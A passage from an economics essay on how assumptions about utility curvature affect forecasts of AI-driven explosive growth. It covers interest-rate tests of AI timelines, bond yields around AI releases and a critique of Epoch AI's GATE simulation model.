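With η at 10, a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in yearly consumption growth lowers the implied interest rate from 20.5% to about 3%. National consumption growth is much steadier than that, but a single household's may not be. Today's interest rates therefore do not rule out a high η.

### How far the estimates reach

All of this evidence comes from people with present-day incomes. At 18% growth, consumption rises a hundredfold in 26 years, and the models depend on the value of η at every consumption level along the way. Interest rates in the data mostly vary by a few percentage points. Mortgage thresholds create rates as high as those in the automated economy, but only on small sums and for a few years.

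Some studies hint that curvature changes with income. Vissing-Jørgensen found that among both shareholders and bondholders, those with larger holdings had a higher EIS. *Cross-Country Heterogeneity in Intertemporal Substitution* (Havranek, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) found that the EIS is higher in rich countries and in countries where more people own shares. If higher income causes the higher EIS, curvature falls as people get richer, as it does in Stone-Geary utility, and growth would speed up instead of fading. But the causation may run the other way, since people who are more willing to postpone consumption are more likely to become rich. Satiation could also still set in at incomes higher than any in the data.

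### The interest-rate test

Financial markets might provide evidence about preferences and forecasts together. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues made this argument in an online essay before writing their paper. If ρ were 1% and growth were certain to be 30% a year, the real interest rate would be 31% with η at 1, 61% with η at 2, and about 17% even with η at their own estimate of 0.53.

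Extinction risk works in the same direction, because savings are worthless if no one is left to use them. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. As evidence that people respond to such risks, Chow and colleagues note that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy.

At the end of 2022, the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, anyone who believed in short timelines could profit by betting that real rates would rise.

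They also checked whether real rates had predicted growth in the past. In the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher yields on inflation-linked bonds preceded faster growth over the following 10 years. They fitted a line to these data, which predicted average growth of 2.6% from the US 10-year yield of 1.6%, but they warned readers not to take the fit seriously.

Real rates have risen a lot since then. *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report, puts the yield on inflation-linked US government bonds on 23 November 2026 at 2.78% for 10 years and 3.19% for 30 years. Four days earlier, a 10-year auction had produced a real yield of 2.903%, which *Inflationsgeschützte US-Anleihen* (2026) describes as the highest at such an auction since July 2002. Buying one dollar of purchasing power 30 years ahead now costs about 37% less than it did at the end of 2022, so the bet that Chow and colleagues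 described would have paid off.

That does not mean it paid off because of AI. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, notes that the US Federal Reserve's bond purchases had pushed the 30-year real yield down to −0.6% by the end of 2021, and that the yield rose sharply once the purchases stopped. Mint's *Inflation isn’t causing the bond selloff. Blame this instead* (2026) attributes much of the rise in 2026 to government debt and to borrowing by companies investing in AI. Such borrowing can raise interest rates even if nobody expects explosive growth.

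Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits rather than AI for the rise in long-term yields, because yields barely moved when AI shares fell in early November 2026. One week is weak evidence, but Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) looked at how interest rates moved around many pieces of news and found that neither AI news nor fiscal news explains the recent increase in the long-run real rate.

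The rise is small compared with the test's prediction. Given the 10-year yield in November 2026, the line that Chow and colleagues fitted predicts growth of just under 4% a year.

### How much probability could the bond market hide?

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain. A bond's price reflects the value of its payment averaged over all possible futures, and a dollar is worth very little in a future where people are hundreds of times richer. It is worth nothing if everyone is dead. Suppose the 30-year real yield would be 3% without AI, and investors assign a probability p to explosive growth or extinction long before the bond matures. The bond then loses roughly a fraction p of its price, and

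1 + yield = 1.03 × (1 − p)^(−1/30).

The yield rises only to 3.4% if p is 10%, and to 5.4% if p is 50%. These figures hardly depend on η, because the payment is already almost worthless in the explosive case when η is 1.

The 3.19% yield of November 2026 implies a p of about 5%. But if the yield without AI were still 1.6%, as it was at the end of 2022, the same calculation would give 37%. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed yield without AI, which many things affect. Silicon Continent reports an estimate that ageing, inequality and slowing growth raised Americans' demand for assets by 415% of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while the supply of assets rose by only 31% of GDP, and that this drove real rates down.

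Shorter bonds provide a stronger test of short timelines. Suppose investors saw a 50% chance that growth would jump to 30% in five years. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, the 10-year real yield would be about 7.5%, compared with the actual 2.78%. Chow and colleagues' claim that markets reject the shortest timelines therefore holds up much better under uncertainty than their claim about the next 30 to 50 years.

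### Who sets the interest rate

Few people seem to expect explosive growth. In Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the two podcast hosts, both economists, discuss the GATE model's projection of 23% world growth in 2027. Each puts the chance of growth above 20% that year at about one in a thousand. Prices that reflect such beliefs contain little information about whether households would save for explosive growth if they expected it.

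The minority who expect explosive growth can't easily move prices. Most households cannot borrow for 30 years at the government's interest rate, and a fund that bets against bonds may lose money for years before others agree with it. Chow and colleagues answer that markets don't need every household to be forward-looking, as long as enough professional investors are. They estimated that if markets were wrong, investors could make $1 trillion in US government bonds alone. Investors who waited until growth had exploded would collect that profit when an extra dollar was worth least to them, but they could sell earlier, as soon as others came to expect the explosion too.

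The gains from AI may also go to a few owners. The Euler equation then holds for each saver's own consumption, and someone who expects to lose their job to a machine has a strong reason to save. Chow and colleagues expected this effect to be modest, because rich investors have the most influence on prices and because growth of 30% would have to benefit nearly everyone. Caleb Maresca disagrees. Maresca's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

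AI shares can serve as insurance against such losses. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a sudden AI advance that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so the household consumes 25% less. AI companies' dividends then grow faster than the economy. If the advance has a 1% chance of happening each year, investors in the model pay 26.5 times the yearly dividend for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If one in five of these advances caused extinction, the figures would be 20.5 and 12.0, because the insurance has no value if everyone dies.

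Chen does not report the safe interest rate, but the model's equations imply it. With Chen's η of 4, the rate is 12.8% without the risk and 10.4% with it, even though the risk raises expected growth in total consumption. Both rates are far too high, which is the risk-free rate puzzle again, but the fall supports Maresca. AI agents wrote nearly all of Chen's paper from a short outline, and its preface lists known errors, including a wrong proposition about when households would block AI. The share prices do not depend on that proposition.

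High prices for AI shares are therefore weak evidence that investors expect to get rich. In the simplest model, a share costs 1/(ρ + (η − 1) × g) times its dividend. With η at 2 and ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 10% would cut that multiple from 33 to 9, because interest rates rise by more than dividend growth. If η is below 1, faster growth raises share prices. Chow and colleagues reverse this condition in one sentence of their draft, although the example that follows is right.

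Long-term bond yields have unexpectedly fallen around major AI releases. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Yields did not change significantly around the other 13. The result held in comparisons with thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates and after controlling for other economic news.

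A standard model with η at 2 implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Good news about AI progress would be odd grounds for either change. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider other explanations, including Maresca's, more saving by the wealthy winners from AI, and a belief that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They cannot tell from their data which is right. Under any of these explanations, investors seem to take AI seriously, and a low yield is a poor measure of how much growth they expect.

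### Disbelief or different preferences

If curvature is constant, investors who expect explosive growth almost certainly don't have preferences that would keep interest rates low. If growth of 30% were certain and ρ were 1%, a real rate of 3.19% would require an η of 0.07, about a seventh of Gruber's estimate. With these preferences, Korinek and Suh's economy would also have no best path.

New goods offer another way out. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to Chow and colleagues' argument that economic growth is not one thing. In Trammell's model, where utility depends on consumption per good, the interest rate is

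r = ρ + η × (consumption growth − growth in the range of goods).

Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could leave the interest rate unchanged. But with η at 1, reconciling 30% growth with a rate of 3.19% would require the range of goods to grow by about 28% a year. New goods can plausibly lower the predicted interest rate, but it is much less plausible that they offset the whole effect of growth.

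Chow and colleagues make the same concession about social comparison. If people cared only about how their consumption compares with the average, growth that everyone shared would not make an extra dollar less valuable, and interest rates would not react to it. If people cared about both absolute and relative consumption, rates would still rise, but by less. Such a preference would also affect whether fast growth is optimal, because each household would save partly to get ahead of others doing the same.

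In a fully automated economy, the return on capital does not depend on η. Machines yield 40% a year in Korinek and Suh's economy whether people choose 36% growth or 2%. If investors were certain that this economy would arrive in 20 years, and safe bonds had to match the return on machines from then on, the 30-year real yield would be about 14% today. In that case, low yields are evidence against the forecast of cheap, self-replicating machines, even if η is 18. This inference fails if investors see machines as very risky, as in Maresca's model, where safe bonds pay almost nothing while capital earns a high return.

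## Rerunning a full simulation with different preferences

In a simple automated economy, one formula shows how each estimate of η would change growth. Larger simulations have no such formula, so testing new preferences means running the whole simulation again. GATE, Epoch AI's simulation model, suits this test because it derives investment from a utility function and anyone can change its settings on a website.

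### How GATE works

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three linked parts.

1. AI development. Spending on chips, chip research and software research raises "effective compute", the number of calculations that computers can do in a year, adjusted for better algorithms.

2. Task automation. People use some of this compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Larger training runs let AI do more tasks, from 10% of them in 2025 to all of them at a run about 60 billion times the largest one at that time, counting gains from better algorithms. The compute left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do each automated task.

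3. The wider economy. Human and digital workers do the tasks, which combine with ordinary capital to produce output. Tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so those that only people can do hold output back. Output goes to consumption, ordinary capital or further AI development.

An imaginary planner makes every decision, with the aim of maximising

∫ e^(−(ρ−n)t) × [c_t^(1−η) − 1] / (1−η) dt,

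where c is consumption per person and n is population growth. This is isoelastic utility, and the −1 only moves its zero point. By default η is 1.45, ρ is 5% and n is 0.25%. Users can set η between 1 and 6, and ρ between 3% and 7%.

The software finds the best path by gradient descent. It divides the future into 160 years and gives the planner five choices in each, or 800 numbers in all. Starting from a guess, it calculates total utility, adjusts all 800 numbers in the direction that raises the total, and repeats until the gains become negligible or it reaches a step limit. Users normally see only the first 80 years. The final years are unreliable because a planner with a known end date has no reason to leave any capital behind. They hardly affect the early years, since utility in year 160 has about 1/2,000 of the weight of utility today.

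Epoch's GATE model omits AI's effect on research outside chips and software, partly because including it could lead to unbounded consumption, which is hard to handle in this kind of optimisation. The model therefore cannot show whether people would choose a path to a singularity.

### Where the preference settings come from

According to its documentation, Epoch AI based η on Havranek's collection of published estimates, in which the average EIS for the United States is 0.594. That gives an η of about 1.7. Epoch then lowered η because the EIS is higher in rich countries and people in GATE quickly become rich.

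Both steps favour fast growth. The 0.594 average does not include Havranek's correction for selective reporting, which puts η for asset owners between 2.5 and 3.3. The income adjustment is also hard to reconcile with a constant η. If the EIS rises as people get richer, η should fall along the path, not just start lower and stay there. According to the documentation, the evidence implies that the EIS rises by about 0.13 each time income doubles. At that rate, the EIS would pass 1 after a little more than three doublings, and η would fall below GATE's permitted range.

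The choice of ρ probably errs in the other direction. Epoch took 5% from studies of how governments discount the benefits of public projects. Such rates usually apply to consumption, so they correspond to ρ + η × g, which already allows for people being richer later. With η at 1.45 and growth at 2%, a 5% rate on consumption implies a ρ of about 2%. GATE applies the full 5% to utility, so the curvature of utility adjusts for people being richer a second time.

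### The $25 trillion result

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, reported that in the default run, 20% of world output immediately goes into AI. During automation, growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) gave more detail. Growth is 23% in 2027 and can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50% to 70% of tasks. Optimal AI investment in 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

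Actual investment was far smaller. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) puts private US investment in AI at about $286 billion in 2025, little more than 1% of the $25 trillion GATE's planner would have spent that year. Epoch's own starting figure for worldwide spending on AI computing is $200 billion in 2024. Yango also cites an estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. If world spending grew 140% in both 2025 and 2026, it would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2026, still only a twentieth of the planner's 2025 spending.

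The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho argue that bringing forward the date when AI can do their work justifies huge spending in advance. The $25 trillion is most of what the world saves, since Epoch puts gross saving at 27% of world output, or about $30 trillion. The planner must therefore take the money from ordinary investment, consumption or both.

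Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons for the gap between the planner's choice and actual investment. AI firms capture only part of the benefits, and investors may doubt that full automation is possible, expect regulation or heavy taxes, or dislike unfamiliar risks. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

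The list omits the possibility that people's η is above 1.45. If it is, some of the gap reflects what people want, and closing it would make them worse off.

### What a different η would do

Epoch has not published GATE results for other values of η. The documentation mentions plans for a sensitivity analysis, but it does not list η among the settings that matter most in Epoch's experience, which are the compute needed for full automation, how gradually automation happens before then, and the returns to research on chips and software.

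The long-run formulas show the direction of the effect. In GATE, once AI can do every task, people can add both chips and ordinary capital, so the economy behaves much like an AK economy until compute approaches a physical limit set by heat. The table applies GATE's range of η and its 5% discount rate to Korinek and Suh's technology. These are new calculations, not runs of GATE.

| Curvature (η) | Growth a year | Share of output saved | Shortest speed-up worth 31% of a year's consumption |
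|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 90% | 1 month |
| 1.45 (GATE's default) | 24% | 68% | 4 months |
| 2 | 17.5% | 55% | 8 months |
| 3 | 12% | 43% | 2.5 years |
| 6 | 6% | 32% | None is long enough |

Varying ρ across the full range GATE permits changes growth much less. With η at 1.45, growth is 25.5% if ρ is 3% and 22.8% if ρ is 7%.

The last column concerns the initial sacrifice of $25 trillion, which is 31% of the world's annual consumption of about $80 trillion. Suppose consumption is about to start growing 23% a year, and people can jump ahead on that path by giving up 31% of this year's consumption. With GATE's default η, a jump of four months makes up for the loss. With η at 3, it takes a jump of two and a half years. With η at 6, even a jump to infinite consumption next year would not be enough, because people expect to be rich soon anyway.

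Higher curvature would probably reduce early investment much more than it delayed full automation. By Epoch's default figures, the compute available for running AI in early 2025 would cost only about $10 billion to buy. If that is the whole stock, GATE's formula for adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding quickly, implies that spending $200 billion on chips in a year adds 1.3 times the existing stock, while spending $25 trillion adds 5.4 times. The planner would pay 125 times as much for about four times as many chips. Spending half of the $25 trillion would add only 17% fewer chips.

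Research spending also has a weak effect. The rate at which chips and algorithms improve rises only with the 0.14 power of spending, so cutting research budgets tenfold slows progress by 28%. The last trillions spent bring full automation forward very little, and a planner with an η of 2 or 3 would have good reason to consume them instead. The $25 trillion figure is probably sensitive to preferences, and the date of full automation probably less so.

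The Euler equation also lets us check a path against different preferences without rerunning the simulation. If consumption grows 23% a year, households with η at 1.45 and ρ at 5% require a return of 38%. With η at 3, they would choose the same path only if the return were 74%.

### Numerical trouble with unusual preferences

A user who changes η on the website may get a wrong answer because, according to *GATE*, gradient descent can fail when η is very large or extremely close to 1. With η at 6, an extra dollar is worth a millionth as much after consumption has risen tenfold, so the software can barely distinguish a good plan for later years from a bad one.

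Epoch built in two checks. The first solves the problem again with far fewer choices, such as a single set of decisions for the whole period before automation. If this cruder plan gives more utility, the main solution is wrong. The second, which Epoch calls spliced utility, replaces isoelastic utility with logarithmic utility above some level of consumption and solves again. If the new plan scores higher than the original plan under the original utility function, the software failed to find the best plan.

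Epoch uses the spliced version only to catch errors, but its solution is also the path people would choose if the curvature of their utility fell to 1 once they were rich. Publishing that path, and another in which curvature rises instead, would show how much the forecast depends on how people value consumption at levels nobody has reached.

### How other settings compare

Epoch has published results for several settings that have nothing to do with the utility function.

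| Change to the default run | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms capture few of the benefits of research | AI investment in 2025 barely changes |
| The same, plus a 50% chance that AI can never do more than 30% of tasks | AI investment in 2025 falls from 24% to about 15% of world output |
| Both, and workers cannot change tasks | 12% growth when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and explosive growth around full automation |
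| Tasks harder to substitute for one another | Growth usually still accelerates sharply |

The "R&D wedge" in the first row makes the planner judge the effect of research spending as if the spending were a tenth of its actual size. Research responds so weakly to spending that the planner then expects progress to be only 28% slower. The printed formula omits one division by the wedge, so taken literally it would make research look more attractive.

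Uncertainty has a larger effect. If AI might never get past 30% of tasks, much of the early spending could be wasted. In this version η also measures the planner's dislike of risk, so changing it would alter both saving and caution. Even with uncertainty and the R&D wedge, the planner invests about $16 trillion, more than 50 times US private investment in 2025.

The adjustment costs for ordinary capital are milder than those for chips. If a year's investment equals the value of the existing capital stock, 27% of the investment is lost. The documentation gives this loss as 70%, but that is roughly the share that survives. For chips, the formula implies a loss of 63%. Epoch has not published results for different adjustment costs.

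How easily one task can substitute for another limits how much the economy can produce at each stage of automation, whatever people prefer. GATE sets the elasticity of substitution at about 0.61. If machines did unlimited amounts of 30% of tasks and every worker moved to the other 70%, output could eventually reach about 2.5 times its starting level. That is enough for five years of 20% growth without further automation. At the lowest elasticity users can choose, about 0.17, output could reach only 1.5 times its starting level.

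Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell, the hosts of Empiricrafting's podcast, tried other settings. Fradkin changed how gradually automation happens, which delayed the surge in growth by a year, to 2028. Benzell chose the highest compute requirement for full automation that the website allows and still got 10% world growth in 2030. He concluded that a user who expects no such acceleration cannot represent that view in the model.

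### What reviewers said

Epoch AI published a review by the economist Ben Golub, who praised GATE for distinguishing better chips, which help only once installed, from better software, which improves every existing chip at once. Golub's main criticism was that the model fixes how well people and AI complement each other, although AI systems that now do routine work might later supervise experts. Golub also asked for a clearer explanation of how Epoch solves the model and justifies its adjustment costs.

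Golub's comments on the planner matter most for judging whether the path is optimal. Golub suggested adding taxes and subsidies to see how a market's path would differ from the planner's. The planner's problem also leaves out harm from AI, such as the loss of control over weapons, so it isn't obvious that firms do too little research.

In *GATE*, Epoch accepts that a single fixed number for complementarity is crude, and defends using a planner as a way to avoid arbitrary assumptions about how AI companies compete. Potlogea and Ho accept that readers should weigh the finding of underinvestment against AI's harms. The utility function also omits these harms, since everyone in GATE survives. If the model included the extinction risks discussed earlier, the same planner could prefer a slower path. *On Not Feeling the AGI* similarly criticizes GATE for leaving out the chance of catastrophe, as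 well as the regulatory, legal and social obstacles that matter most if AI progress is gradual.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found GATE too cautious. Its 95th-percentile scenario is less aggressive than Greenblatt's median expectation. Greenblatt had the impression that the model effectively ignores AI systems that work much better or faster than people. Greenblatt also couldn't tell which of GATE's settings differed from those in earlier models or which of its many assumptions affected the results, and one simulation never finished. Potlogea and Ho reply that software in GATE could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000% a year.

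Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring that critics criticize the model from both sides. This is weak support for its numbers, because errors in opposite directions need not be the same size.

In Benzell's experience with the model, the planner's utility function mainly determines the saving rate, and does so in a confusing and unrealistic way. Automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who save differently, and governments can change national saving by running deficits. Benzell would rather let users set the saving rate directly. That would make the forecast easier to explore, but without the link to utility, users could no longer ask whether people would want the path. Reporting the saving rate alongside the utility function serves both purposes.

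### When preferences change only the size of an effect

Some conclusions hold for many utility functions. Yango models an economy in which young people work, save and decide how many children to have, and old people live on their savings. Firms use ordinary capital and AI capital. Yango compares a burst of AI progress with a rise in life expectancy.

AI progress makes capital more productive, so firms demand more of it and its return rises. The return falls when people live longer, because they save more for retirement and capital becomes more plentiful. Yango proves that the direction of each effect does not depend on the choice of utility function. Preferences can still affect how far returns move, because they determine how strongly saving responds. In Yango's robustness checks, changing the utility function doesn't change the direction of the effects on wages and fertility either. Those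 effects reverse only when AI is assumed to be a much closer substitute for labour than standard estimates suggest.

This kind of result is reliable when the question is about direction and saving affects growth only temporarily. In Yango's model, the extra output from AI is largest at the start and then fades, and AI capital complements human labour overall. But in a fully automated economy, saving determines the long-run growth rate, so preferences can change the type of path, as the earlier checks with exponential utility showed.

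Even there, some claims about direction are safe. In the table above, growth ranges from 6% to 35% over the values of η that GATE permits, always above the recent world average of 3%. Claims about thresholds are less safe, because growth passes 30% only when η is close to 1.

### What a modeller should report

Readers can judge whether a projected path is optimal if its authors report the following:

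- The utility function, with η and ρ, and whether ρ discounts utility or money.
- The saving rate, consumption per person and implied interest rate for each year, including how far consumption falls below its actual level in the first year.
- Growth, saving and the date of full automation for several values of η, such as 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, and for at least one utility function whose curvature rises with consumption.
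- Whether total utility is finite and the path meets the transversality condition. For a numerical solution, the authors should also say how the path changes when they extend the final date.
- Whether the software finds the same path from different starting guesses and after small changes to the settings, a check that Epoch AI recommends to GATE's users.
- Who chooses the path, and which spillovers and dangers, including extinction, they take into account.
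- Whether consumption is a single good or a growing range of goods, and how the authors measure its growth.
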